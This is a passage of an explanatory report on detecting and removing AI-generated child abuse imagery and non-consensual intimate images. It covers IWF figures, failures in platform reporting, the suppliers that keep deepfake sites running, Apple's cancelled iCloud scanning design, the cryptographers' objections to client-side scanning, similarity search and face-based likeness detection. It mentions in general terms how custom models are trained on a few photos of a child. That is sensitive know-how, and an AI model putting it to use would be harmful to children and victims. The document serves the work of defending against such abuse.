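The number of still images probably fell in 2025. The IWF's two-year total of 15,036 items implies 7,007 in 2024. Subtracting the videos leaves about 6,994 stills in 2024, against 4,586 in 2025, a fall of about a third. The charity's analysts have seen people move from still images to video as free video models improved. In the first half of 2026, the number of stills jumped to 6,310. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) compares this with 4,512 for the whole of 2025, slightly below the figure in the IWF's annual data. By either count, the total for those six months was higher than for all of 2025 and nearly as high as for all of 2024.

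None of these numbers measures how much of this material exists. The IWF says its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that the 4,586 stills were 1% of the 449,298 images the charity recorded as showing child sexual abuse in 2025. Generated images that no list could have anticipated were therefore still a small part of the child abuse images analysts found. The true share may be higher, because analysts can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only if they know the child and know that the scene never happened. New images are also harder to find than old ones because they are not yet on any list.

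More worryingly, the IWF reports that someone with an ordinary laptop can make a model that produces new images of a particular child on demand, using 20 to 30 pictures of the child and as little as 15 minutes. The technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds a small file to an existing image model to teach it a particular subject. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum, some of them trained on known abuse victims. A list could include every existing photograph of such a child and still miss the new images the model produces.

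Children are also finding fakes of themselves. Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the counselling service Childline, lets under-18s in Britain report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child thought at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed criminal material in 268 of the 2026 reports, up from 221 the year before. The service has only let children mark images as fake since 2025, so growing use of that option may explain part of the rise.

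### How an image reaches a list

Reporting is one of the main ways that images get onto lists, so the size of *k* depends on how well reporting works. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 people in the United States who had tried to get platforms to remove intimate images of them or to act on threats to share such images. Some could barely file a report. One woman had blocked and unblocked a man who was threatening to post her pictures, and Reddit then wouldn't let her report him. She had also deleted his abusive messages on Discord, which she needed as evidence to report him there.

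Filing a report often achieved little. Platforms left images visible while they reviewed them. One woman's photograph stayed on Tumblr for two weeks, and by then people had downloaded it and passed it on to other sites. If the halving time were two days, as in the example above, a list that received the hash at that point would have had almost nothing left to block. Instagram told another participant that accounts using her nude photographs as profile pictures did not break its rules.

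Thirteen interviews can't establish how often reports fail, and all of them took place before the 48-hour rule in the United States and the British matching measure came into force. Other research has also found problems with reporting, though. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 audit of X in which reports of non-consensual nudity led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints got images taken down quickly. The Berkman Klein Center compared the reporting systems of seven platforms in 2026 and found them opaque, inconsistent and burdensome.

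A case at Meta shows how important it is to get an image listed. In July 2024 the company's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its moderation decisions, ruled on two explicit AI images, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had already removed the American image from an earlier post and added it to its matching bank, the company's internal hash list. When another user posted the image in a Facebook group, Meta's software removed it automatically.

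The Indian image was on Instagram. A user reported it, and Meta closed the report after 48 hours because nobody had reviewed it. The user appealed, and Meta closed the appeal the same way. Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case. When asked why the image had not been in the bank, Meta said it had relied on news coverage to add the American image, and the Indian one had received no such coverage.

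The matching software was available for both images, but the outcomes differed because journalists had written about one of them. Fakes of private people almost never get press coverage, so a company that depends on the news to fill its bank will mostly protect celebrities. Ofcom now asks platforms to add the hash of any abusive image they become aware of. That should narrow the gap, but it would not have helped while the report of the Indian image sat unread.

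### Tools, hosts and payments

Services that generate images or display them to the public depend on a fairly small number of suppliers. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) describes a study of these suppliers that Sarah Morgan and Sophie Nightingale of Lancaster University and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College published in September 2026. Farid helped to develop PhotoDNA, so he is not an opponent of matching. The three researchers checked 400 web addresses between 5 February and 19 March 2026 and found 88 sites that hosted AI-generated NCII, including 38 dedicated to it.

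They then used web-analysis tools to identify the companies whose services the sites used. One site can use several companies for the same purpose, so they counted identifications instead of sites. Among the 38 dedicated sites, Cloudflare accounted for 33 of 43 identifications for hosting and 34 of 39 for the domain-name system, which directs a typed web address to the right machine. The hosting figure may overstate Cloudflare's share, because a site behind its delivery network shows Cloudflare's addresses even if another company stores the files. Google supplied the security certificates for 31 of the sites and accounted for 20 of 40 advertising identifications.

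Suppliers can refuse this business. Cloudflare's transparency report for the first half of 2025 lists no voluntary domain terminations and, in a separate category, 1,475 terminations involving CSAM. Google said it blocks advertisements and suspends accounts that break its rules, but could not investigate without the names of the sites. Morgan and her colleagues didn't test what happens when a supplier cuts off a site, and the operator may move to another supplier.

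Nudify services, which undress the person in a photograph, also rely on large companies. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked at 85 of these sites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and that 53 used Google's sign-in. Some took card payments through services such as PayPal and Coinbase, directly or through an intermediary. Indicator (2025) also found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudifiers on Meta's platforms in one year, and found such tools in Apple's and Google's app stores. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that YouTube and X sent more than 5.7 million users to nudify apps between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026). Platforms could refuse the advertisements without analysing any images in users' posts.

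The image tool can also check its own output without any list. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, propose that it compare the face in the user's picture with the face in the result, run a detector for sexual content on the result, and withhold the result if the faces match and the content is sexual. Free software exists for both the comparison and the detection. The check would miss a celebrity fake made from a text prompt, because there is no input picture to compare, and ordinary nudity detectors may pass a sexualised pose in which the woman stays dressed. It would also stop an adult from making such a picture of herself, because software can't determine whether she consented. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban, starting on 2 December, on AI systems that are designed to make non-consensual intimate images or that lack reasonable safeguards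 against it.

Controls on services have a large gap too. A custom model that runs offline on a laptop needs no host, app store or payment company, and people who have downloaded the file can share it privately. Legal deterrents are also unreliable. Cuevas and Ribeiro, in a 2026 study that Fontana and colleagues cite, followed three forums where people made sexual deepfakes and found that a new American law did not suppress the activity. When an image from an offline model reaches a platform, matching its copies may be one of the few remedies left.

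### How often people post the same image

Defenders of matching reply that much of the harm comes from copies, and victims' accounts support them. One of the 13 people Qiwei and colleagues interviewed had nude photographs stolen in a Snapchat breach. Google removed links to the pictures, but the sites reposted them, and this person filled in Google's form four to six times, two or three days apart. The Sexual Violence Prevention Association (SVPA) reports that every survivor interviewed for its study with the campaign group Equality Now had suffered repeated reposting. Google Search now uses StopNCII's hashes, which could spare someone like the Snapchat victim most of those requests, even though the sites hosting the pictures would never check a hash list.

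Interviews like these tend to reach people whose ordeal has lasted a long time, so they probably overstate how often images come back. The Snapchat pictures were also photographs. An abuser with a stolen photograph has to keep using it, whereas one with a nudify app can make a new fake whenever a platform blocks the old one.

Copies of generated images do circulate, however, and once an image is listed, its copies match just as a photograph's would. The IWF puts realistic generated images on the same hash list as photographs. Most of the 38 dedicated sites in the infrastructure study held thousands of abusive files, and more than a quarter held tens of thousands, so at least ten sites together held more than 100,000. People evidently collect these images and keep them online. The study concentrated on celebrities and did not count how many files appeared on more than one site.

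On X, the repost button displays the original post again, so removing the original removes every repost, and matching adds nothing. Matching helps when somebody saves the picture and uploads it as a new file, on X or elsewhere. Fontana and colleagues did not measure either kind of sharing.

The argument depends on how many times people post each generated image, and none of this research measures that. For celebrities, the large archives make repetition likely, and matching on search engines and big platforms should catch many of the copies. For private individuals, who were the targets of 96% of the abusive requests in the Hugging Face experiment, there is almost no evidence about what happens after the image is made. Some of those images probably go no further than private messages, which Ofcom's measure does not cover. Platforms could answer much of this by counting, from their own records,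 how many of the generated images they remove had already appeared on their service.

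## The cryptographers' case against scanning private messages

Ofcom's measure does not apply when someone sends a fake image directly to a friend. On an end-to-end encrypted app, the company couldn't match the image on its server anyway, because the same image sent to two people passes through as two unrelated strings of random-looking data.

Client-side scanning gets round this by checking the picture on the sender's phone before encryption, or on the recipient's after decryption. Hundreds of cryptographers and security researchers have publicly opposed it. Apple was the first company to publish a concrete design, in August 2021, and much of the argument is about that design.

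### Apple's plan for iCloud Photos

Apple's plan applied to photographs being uploaded to iCloud Photos, the company's online photo storage, and not to messages. It looked only for known CSAM. At the same time, Apple announced a separate tool that warns children about nude pictures in its Messages app. It uses a classifier on the phone and reports nothing to Apple, though it could notify a young child's parents.

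The plan started with the hash list. Apple (2021) explained that it could not inspect the abuse images itself because NCMEC is the only non-governmental body in the United States that may legally hold them. To guard against wrong or planted entries, Apple would keep only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had supplied independently. It would then encrypt, or "blind", the list so that phone owners couldn't read it, and ship the same list to every phone inside the operating system.

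Before each upload, the phone calculates the photo's NeuralHash and checks it against the blinded list by private set intersection, a protocol that reveals only which items two lists share. The protocol uses arithmetic in which it is easy to raise a number to a power but infeasible to find the power from the result. Apple picks a secret number *a*. For each listed hash *x*, it puts *P* = *x*ᵃ in the phone's table, and it publishes *L* = *g*ᵃ for an agreed number *g*. For a photo with hash *y*, the phone looks up the entry *P* at the position where *y* would be. It picks two random numbers *b* and *c*, sends Apple *Q* = *y*ᵇ*g*ᶜ, and encrypts a small file about the photo with the key *K* = *P*ᵇ*L*ᶜ.

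Apple can calculate *Q*ᵃ, which is *y*ᵃᵇ*g*ᵃᶜ. If the photo is on the list, *x* equals *y*, so *Q*ᵃ is the same as *K* and the lock opens. Otherwise the two numbers differ by a random factor and the file stays locked. The phone can't tell which has happened, because without *a*, every entry in the table looks random. A PDQ comparison tolerates small differences, but here a copy matches only if its NeuralHash is identical to the listed one.

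The small file, which Apple called a safety voucher, holds the photo's hash and a low-resolution copy under a second lock. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes how the phone uses threshold secret sharing to split the key to that lock into shares, so that Apple needs a set number of them to rebuild it. Suppose the key is 5 and the threshold is two. The phone picks a line that starts at 5 and rises by a random amount, say 3, at each step, and puts one point of the line in each voucher: (1, 8), (2, 11), (3, 14). Apple can't work out the key from one point, because lines through it can start at any height. With two points, Apple can reconstruct the line and see that it starts at 5. Curves of higher degree need more points, and Apple set the threshold at 30. The cryptography blog Decentralized Thoughts (2021) described the result as a new variant of private set intersection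 that reveals the overlap only when it is large enough.

Because only matching vouchers yield a share, ordinary photos never count towards the 30. Apple could still have counted how many outer locks opened on an account below the threshold, so phones would mix in fake vouchers that would also open but contain only noise. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers could open the low-resolution copies of the matching photos and no others. A second perceptual hash, kept on the server, would filter out pictures altered to fool NeuralHash. Human reviewers would look at the rest, and if they saw abuse, they would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

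Apple chose a threshold of 30 matches by assuming one false match per million photos, about 33 times the rate it had measured, and requiring less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of wrongly flagging an account. At the assumed rate, a library would need nearly six million photos to reach that chance if false matches occur independently. But independence is doubtful, because if one photo of a scene produces a false match, forty near-identical shots of it could do the same. Only the second hash and the reviewers could then prevent a mistaken report.

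### Why Apple dropped it

Apple paused the plan a month after announcing it, following public protests. By then outsiders had extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing iPhone software and built pairs of different images with the same hash. Apple cancelled the tool in December 2022, saying in a statement reported by Gizmodo that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data".

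Apple gave a fuller explanation in a letter of 31 August 2023 to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group campaigning for the scan. *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*, an article by Pitz for the German news site netzpolitik.org, includes the full text. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that the company had found it could not carry out the plan without endangering users' privacy and security. He said scanning would give data thieves a new target and could create a desire to search other encrypted services and other kinds of content. A tool built for one government might also have to serve others. He added that scanning systems on other platforms had flagged innocent people over ordinary pictures of their babies.

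Some of these reasons don't fit the 2021 design well. Family photographs aren't on a list of known abuse images, so classifiers probably caused most of the baby-picture cases. Neuenschwander reported no flaw in the cryptography, but he also asked how users could be sure that nobody had turned the tool towards political activity or religious persecution. Apple had answered that question in 2021 with outside audits and a promise to refuse such requests. By 2023 it evidently no longer thought that answer was good enough, or no longer expected customers to believe it.

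Two people using the names Amy and Jessica brought a proposed class action over Apple's failure to limit the spread of CSAM on iCloud. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026), Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case in July. She found that no existing law requires companies to look for such material and said that fixing the problem was up to lawmakers.

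### Fourteen authors and a run of letters

The fullest statement of the case against scanning is *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, October 2021), a report on client-side scanning in general and Apple's design in particular. Its fourteen authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, who helped invent the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. They praise Apple for publishing its design but conclude that no version of the technology would help the police much without putting law-abiding people at undue risk.

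In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have forced encrypted apps to scan messages. Researchers made the case against scanning in open letters in July 2023, May 2024, September 2024, September 2025 and December 2026. The September 2024 letter responded to a draft that, according to CEPIS's *Open Letter Calls on Academics to Oppose EU's Proposed Child Sexual Abuse*, required client-side scanning on encrypted messaging services. The September 2025 letter had nearly 500 signatories from 34 countries when Help Net Security published *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. The latest letter, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), had 594 signatories from 34 countries on 1 December. Castro's *Chat Control* (2026) reports more than 600 by the next day. A shorter letter from 18 specialists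 in November 2025 dealt with voluntary scanning.

The signature counts show that many specialists share the view, as signing required a doctorate or equivalent, but they add no evidence for it. Phoenix 11, a group of survivors whose childhood abuse was recorded, objected in *We Are Those Children* that, as far as it could tell, nobody had consulted survivors about the researchers' first letter.

### Whose device it is

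The researchers' first premise is that a phone is no longer private if it checks its owner's files for somebody else. Abelson and colleagues distinguish spaces people use for themselves from spaces they share with others. Antivirus software and ad blockers also inspect what is on a device, but they do so for its owner. The researchers also argue that the cost of searching people limits how many a government searches. The average American wiretap in 2020 cost $119,000. A scanner on every phone removes that limit. The 2026 letter compares such a scanner to a camera in every living room that looks for domestic disputes and forwards the footage to the police.

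The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, answered the first letter almost line by line the week after it appeared. Its reply, *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*, compares scanning to a smoke alarm. The reply argues that scanning would check only pictures leaving the device, that WhatsApp already checks files for malware on the phone, and that scanning and encryption have no technical link.

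Abelson and colleagues concede that, in a narrow sense, the message is still encrypted from end to end, but they argue that this hardly matters once software has already read it. According to heise's *Cybersecurity Experts*, the 18 specialists concluded that a service that scans messages and reports the results may no longer be able to call itself end-to-end encrypted, even if it scans by choice.

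Neither comparison fits Apple's design well. A smoke alarm warns the people in the house, but Apple's system would have alerted only Apple, once matches passed the threshold, and not the phone's owner. Apple's nudity warning for children is much closer to a smoke alarm. The camera comparison assumes that someone sees the footage of innocent households, but private set intersection would have kept Apple from learning anything about photos that didn't match. The camera comparison works better against classifiers that look for new abuse images, because each false alarm shows a private picture to a stranger.

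Better cryptography can largely address the fear that innocent pictures will be exposed, but it doesn't settle whom the software serves. People can reasonably object to a search on behalf of the police even if it finds nothing. The Centre's assurance that scanners will leave stored files alone also rests only on a rule. Abelson and colleagues point out that a minor change to the software would extend the search to files the owner never meant to send.

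### A list nobody may read

Users can't check what a scanner searches for. Showing them the images would be a crime, and publishing the hashes would help offenders test their files. It might also expose victims, since one researcher has decoded PhotoDNA hashes into rough thumbnails. Abelson and colleagues conclude that the secrecy such a system needs is incompatible with accountability. A government could bribe, pressure or hack whoever keeps the list, and phone owners would never know.

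Apple had foreseen this objection. It proposed to publish a root hash, a short fingerprint of the whole encrypted list, for each version of its software. Owners could compare the published value with the one on their phone, so Apple could not secretly give one person a different list. An auditor could visit Apple and receive proof, without seeing an image or a raw hash, that the list contained exactly the entries the child-safety organisations had in common.

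Abelson and colleagues found the audit poorly specified because Apple hadn't said who would carry it out. They also doubted the two-government rule, since Apple could drop it under pressure and governments can cooperate. If Russia and Belarus submitted the same hashes, for example, Apple would have to accept them or redefine its rule.

Apple did not use everything the mathematics allows. A company that has published the right kind of fingerprint of a secret list can prove that a given item is not on the list without revealing anything else. A newspaper could ask for this proof about a photograph of the Tiananmen protests. The proof would also catch a trick that Abelson and colleagues describe, in which someone alters a real abuse image until its hash equals that of a political picture. An inspector who looked at the source images would see only abuse, but the company could no longer prove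 that the political picture's hash was absent. However, somebody has to know which picture to ask about, and nobody will ask about a private photograph of a dissident that only the secret police possess.

These methods can show that the list hasn't changed in secret, that everyone has the same one, and that the named organisations approved every entry. They can't show whether the organisations were right to approve an entry, or who should choose the organisations. This matters less for CSAM, because reviewers can usually see whether a picture shows abuse. Apple likewise argued that a planted entry would lead to a report only if someone also told the reviewers to flag that picture. The protection therefore depends on the reviewers' instructions, which no proof about the list covers.

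### Errors at the scale of a messaging service

Messaging apps carry so much material that even a small error rate produces many errors. Abelson and colleagues illustrate this with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, which would send millions of messages a day to reviewers. In their 2023 letter, the researchers predicted millions of errors a day from scanning a single provider in the EU. The Canadian Centre asked where that estimate came from, and objected that the researchers call for an "acceptable" number of errors without giving one. The Centre argued that people accept errors from speed cameras and airport scanners and build procedures to deal with them. It added that critics made the same prediction about PhotoDNA and "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized".

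The two sides are partly talking about different technologies. The table shows what three rates would mean for a billion harmless images.

| Harmless images flagged | Source of the rate | False alarms per billion images |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | The 2026 letter, which says no system for new material or grooming can currently get below "a few percent" | 30 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | Abelson and colleagues' illustration | 1 million |
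| 1 in a million | Apple's cautious assumption for known images | 1,000 |

The researchers' argument is stronger for new images. In Euronews (2023), critics of the EU proposal told the commissioner responsible, Ylva Johansson, that no technology could reliably detect new material or grooming. The Canadian Centre's main reply is that Google's classifier processes millions of images a year, but that figure doesn't show how many the classifier gets wrong. The Centre's experience counts for more with known images, and reviewers can handle a thousand false alarms in a billion.

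The 2026 letter still rejects matching against known images. It argues that recent research, including work on PhotoDNA, shows that perceptual hashes are less precise and less secure than their makers claimed, so an attacker could deliberately generate false accusations. The rates in the table don't measure this risk. The Centre compares such an attack to pulling a fire alarm, which societies deter by punishing the culprit. The comparison is fair for a prank, but a person who receives a doctored picture may not know that anyone has framed them, let alone who did it.

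### Where offenders would go

Abelson and colleagues expect motivated offenders to switch apps once they know theirs scans messages, while the general public stays because their friends are there, so innocent people would lose privacy with little benefit to the police. The scan in Apple's plan would have been even easier to avoid, since turning off iCloud Photos turned it off.

The Canadian Centre calls this fatalism. It argues that no rule stops every offender, but that each obstacle makes abuse harder to commit. It uses perceptual hashes to detect and remove tens of thousands of images a day, even though offenders try to evade the hashes.

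There is some evidence for its view. Abelson and colleagues themselves note that Facebook reported more than 20 million suspected cases of CSAM in the United States in 2020, when its scanning was public knowledge. Many people evidently don't leave a service that scans, though nobody publishes how many of the reports led to an investigation or a conviction. The Centre's own removals are weaker evidence about messaging apps, because its system searches websites, and offenders can't opt out of that search the way they can leave one messaging app for another.

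Governments could stop offenders from switching to apps that don't scan by requiring every app to do so, but Signal has said it would leave the EU rather than comply. They could also put the scanner in the phone's operating system, where it would cover all apps. Abelson and colleagues think this is the most dangerous choice, because a scanner at that level could copy files, record passwords and turn on the microphone. They cite Green Dam, a filter that China ordered for all new PCs in 2009, which had a bug that let any website a user visited take over the computer. The Canadian Centre's statement that client-side scanning has no technical connection with outsiders gaining access to a device is therefore too strong. Apple had limited its scanner to photos being uploaded, which Abelson and colleagues accept made such an attack much less likely, but the limit also made the scan easy to avoid.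 A scanner that offenders can't avoid needs more access to the phone, so any fault in it would do more harm to everyone else.

### What the scanner looks for next

Green Dam's makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. The researchers' last premise is that any scanner can be repurposed in this way by updating its list or software. Apple promised in 2021 to refuse government requests to repurpose its scanner. Abelson and colleagues reply that Apple had given way to governments before, when it moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres under a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

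The Canadian Centre points out that critics made the same prediction about PhotoDNA on servers 15 years earlier, and asks "where are the allegations of such abuse?" The question is fair, since the 2023 letter called the risk of abuse extremely high but gave no measured rate. But a scanner on a phone could search everything the owner has kept there, while a server can search only what people send to it, so a government has more to gain from changing what a phone scanner looks for.

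Abelson and colleagues also wrote that once phones can block content, courts might order them to block non-consensual intimate imagery, and copyright owners might then sue for the same. Most victims of such imagery would have a far stronger claim than a film studio. Yet the safeguards that made Apple's design defensible for CSAM would fail for intimate images, even if the cryptography stayed the same.

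Apple would list a hash only if organisations under two governments had supplied it independently. Victims usually submit a hash to one service, StopNCII, so the rule would discard nearly all of their hashes. Apple's threshold of 30 matches works for catching people who collect abuse images, but a man who sends one picture of his former partner to her colleagues would never reach it. If Apple lowered the threshold to one, every false match would show a private photo to a reviewer. Reviewers could recognise child abuse from a low-resolution copy, but they couldn't see whether an adult had consented, and if the hash was unverified, nobody else would have checked. A scanner for intimate images in private messages would therefore depend almost entirely on trusting whoever submitted the hash, even though a wrong match exposes the most there.

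Child-protection groups conclude instead that, because the purpose of scanning could change, the law should define it. Terre des Hommes' *We support the draft Regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2023) argues that the EU proposal would mostly place existing voluntary practice under public rules. In April 2026, when the legal basis for that practice was about to lapse, 247 organisations argued in Eurochild's *This is sadly no April Fool's joke* (2026) that detection at scale was "indispensable". The cryptographers' 2026 letter instead backs the European Parliament's position that scanning should be limited to suspects whom a judicial authority has identified. This protects everyone else, but it can miss offenders who would first come under suspicion through a match. The two sides disagree about how many undetected offenders a society should accept in exchange for not searching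 everyone, which no protocol can resolve.

### Posts meant for everyone

The central premise of the researchers' case doesn't apply to Ofcom's measure, which covers only public content. Abelson and colleagues treat a blog as a public space even if it runs on the author's own computer, because anyone on the internet can read it. Someone who posts a picture to a social network has already shown it to the company and to strangers. The report by Abelson and colleagues treats scanning on servers as existing practice and lists some advantages, such as keeping the algorithm away from attackers and having human reviewers available.

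In the letters, the researchers defend private communication, whether or not it is encrypted. The 2026 letter also opposes server-side scanning of private messages that are not end-to-end encrypted, a practice EU law now permits for a limited time. EU negotiators had provisionally left end-to-end encrypted content out of the permanent law by late November, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), yet the researchers still objected. Read alone, their demand that detection never apply to an entire service would rule out Ofcom's measure, but the whole letter is about private communications.

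Other parts of their case also apply to public posts. Outsiders can't check a platform's hash list, and the company can change it without updating users' phones, where a researcher might notice. Ofcom asks platforms to secure their lists against tampering and remove wrong entries, but it doesn't ask them to publish a fingerprint of the list or prove that a given lawful picture is absent from it. Platforms could do both without revealing any victim's image. The argument about errors applies too, though a reviewer who checks a wrongly flagged public post sees only what its author chose to publish.

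Abelson and colleagues treat cloud drives as a grey area between private and public, and ask whether the owner intends the space to be private. This is close to Ofcom's test of whether a user has communicated the content publicly. Under either test, a folder of holiday photographs would be private and a forum post linking to stolen pictures would be public.

Ofcom and the cryptographers differ over public posts on encrypted services, which Ofcom says can exist. If a company couldn't read a channel on its servers, it could match the channel's pictures only on members' phones, through the same app that holds their private chats. Abelson and colleagues count an end-to-end encrypted messenger as a private space, so all of their objections would apply. For now, the two positions don't conflict in practice because Ofcom's condition is that matching be technically feasible, wording that victim-support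 groups want to tighten.

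## Searching by resemblance, by face and in generators' own records

Even on public posts, where matching raises the fewest objections, a hash list can't find a picture that nobody has reported. To look for such pictures, platforms can search for uploads that resemble a stored picture without being copies of it, search for a particular person's face, or ask the company behind an AI tool whether the tool made a picture. Each method requires different data to be stored beforehand, so the methods differ in who gives up some privacy.

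### Near in meaning

Similarity search compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network produces for pictures, and returns the stored embeddings closest to the upload's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of both lists as vectors. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products cancel out and the similarity is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

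Training determines which pictures a network places close together. To build a copy detector, engineers train the network on many altered versions of one picture until their embeddings are nearly identical and far from those of other pictures. General-purpose networks such as Meta's DINOv2 group pictures by what they show. This helps when someone has heavily cropped or rotated a picture, but the network may also match two different photographs of the same object, as Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni point out in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026). This is a serious weakness for intimate images, because a search that starts from one woman's stolen photograph may return other women in the same pose, most of whom agreed to the picture.

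Speed is a smaller problem. Comparing one upload with a billion stored embeddings of 384 numbers each takes 384 billion multiplications. A modern data-centre processor can do that in a fraction of a second, but repeating it for millions of uploads a day is wasteful. Approximate nearest-neighbour search avoids most of these multiplications. In one version, the software draws a random plane through the space of embeddings and gives each picture a 1 or a 0 depending on which side its embedding falls. Two embeddings with a similarity of 0.9 are about 26 degrees apart and fall on the same side 86% of the time, compared with 50% for two unrelated embeddings, which are at right angles.

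Twenty planes give each picture a 20-bit label, and the software files pictures with the same label together. The two similar pictures share a label only 4.5% of the time, so the software uses 100 different sets of planes, which raises the chance that they share at least one label to 99%. An unrelated picture has about a one in a million chance of sharing a label in any one set, so across all 100 sets the software has to check roughly 95,000 candidates out of a billion. Real pictures cluster more than random ones, so in practice it has to check more.

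Faster search does not prevent false matches on lawful pictures that look alike. Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for a company that develops provenance technology, tested 21 image fingerprints on registries of up to 98,985 images. Their main collection was product photographs from online shops. They altered registered pictures, searched for them, and set each threshold so that about one comparison in ten million would give a false match. The best copy detectors found up to 75.5% of the altered pictures, and DINOv2 found 65.0%. The stronger detectors were trained on data licensed only for non-commercial use, which may rule them out for a commercial platform.

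A false-match rate of one in ten million applies to each comparison, and the number of comparisons grows with the registry. If a platform received ten million uploads in a week, 1,000 of them copies of listed images, and checked them against a registry of 98,985 images, it would make almost a trillion comparisons. It would get about 99,000 false matches and 755 true ones, a precision below 1%. To reach 90%, it would need a false-match rate more than a thousand times lower, and a stricter threshold would also miss some of the 755 true matches. A list the size of StopNCII's, about 2 million images, would produce some 20 times as many false matches.

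Similarity search might work better on ordinary uploads than on the benchmark, where near-copies caused most of the false matches because shops reuse photographs for different products and colours. But intimate images resemble one another too. Adding a second check that looks for the same small details in corresponding places did not improve detection in the image tests at the same level of false matches.

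Some tests search only for images whose originals are in the store. For *Provenance of AI-Generated Images* (2025), researchers altered 9,000 generated images in six ways, embedded them with five different networks, and counted a success whenever the closest stored embedding belonged to the right original. Several networks did very well, but the test did not show whether they could recognise an image with no original in the store. Most uploads to a platform are of this kind, and the search still returns a nearest neighbour for each of them.

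Resemblance is therefore more useful for helping moderators than for blocking uploads automatically. A moderator who has confirmed one fake could pull up the 50 pictures most similar to it and look for others made from the same photograph. This adds a manageable 50 pictures to the review queue per confirmed fake, and any lawful ones stay up.

### From the clothed photograph to the fake

A nudify tool starts from an ordinary photograph, which the victim often still has. If software could link the fake to that photograph, she could submit her public pictures before anyone misused them. As with hashes, this is most likely to work when the edit keeps the pose and background, but little research has tested it directly.

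The platform would also need a nudity classifier to avoid acting on her own innocent posts. It would act only if an upload matched a listed clothed photograph and showed nudity. A classifier alone can't tell whether someone consented to a nude picture, but a nude version of a listed clothed photograph is almost certainly a fake, and she has already objected to it. StopNCII accepts only nude, semi-nude or sexual images, so somebody would have to set up a new kind of list, which would hold data about a great many harmless pictures.

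The closest work is *EditTrack* (2025), a method for deciding whether someone made a suspicious image by editing a particular original. An investigator runs both images through several editing models, using an approximation of the editing instruction. If one model turns both into something very similar to the suspicious image and the others don't, the investigator concludes that this model made it from that original.

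Using the method on a nude fake would produce more nude fakes of the victim. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study of the technical questions that new laws leave open, reports that creating such images of an adult without her consent is now an offence in England and Wales. An investigator would need at least the victim's agreement, and no agreement would make it lawful to use the method on a nude fake of a child. The method also tests one pair of pictures at a time, so it could confirm a suspected original but couldn't search for one.

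### Enrolling a face

A woman whose partner filmed her while she was unconscious has no file to hash, but a platform could search for her face. Face-recognition software turns a face into a template, an embedding that stays similar across different pictures of the same person. A platform that holds her template can search every new upload for her face, including newly made fakes.

YouTube runs a system of this kind, called likeness detection. According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), it opened to members of YouTube's Partner Program in October 2025 and to all creators aged 18 or over in May 2026. It is still experimental and unavailable in some countries. To enrol, a channel's owner or manager submits a government-issued ID and a short selfie video. YouTube then builds a template from the selfie and the person's own uploads. The ID check protects other people as well as YouTube, because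 without it a stalker could enrol a woman's face and receive a list of new videos in which she appears.

The software scans each new video once and doesn't go back to older ones. Possible matches go into a queue, where the enrolled person can ask for removal, make a copyright complaint or leave the video up. YouTube weighs each removal request and may refuse, for example because the video is a parody. Since August 2026, a likeness claim can also block a video completely.

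YouTube keeps an enrolled user's selfie video, full legal name and template for up to three years after their last sign-in, or until they turn the feature off. To find enrolled faces, the software must also scan everyone else's, including children's. YouTube says it immediately discards data on faces that match no enrolled user, and that the system can't identify those people. YouTube's legal basis for using the data is consent for enrolled users and "legitimate interests", which doesn't require consent, for everyone else.

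There is little public evidence of how well the system works. YouTube told Axios that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal in the past year (*YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026). That could mean few harmful fakes reached YouTube, the software missed many, or creators didn't mind most of what it found. YouTube also warns that the queue may contain genuine footage, so the software evidently finds faces more reliably than it recognises fakes.

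YouTube has since been adding a voice check meant to make matches more accurate, according to Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*. Stout (2026), in *Made on YouTube 2026*, reports that the tool will come to mobile phones first and voice will follow later. TikTok was testing a similar tool in July, according to Priyadarshini (2026), in *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*. Meta had already begun testing face search against scam advertisements.

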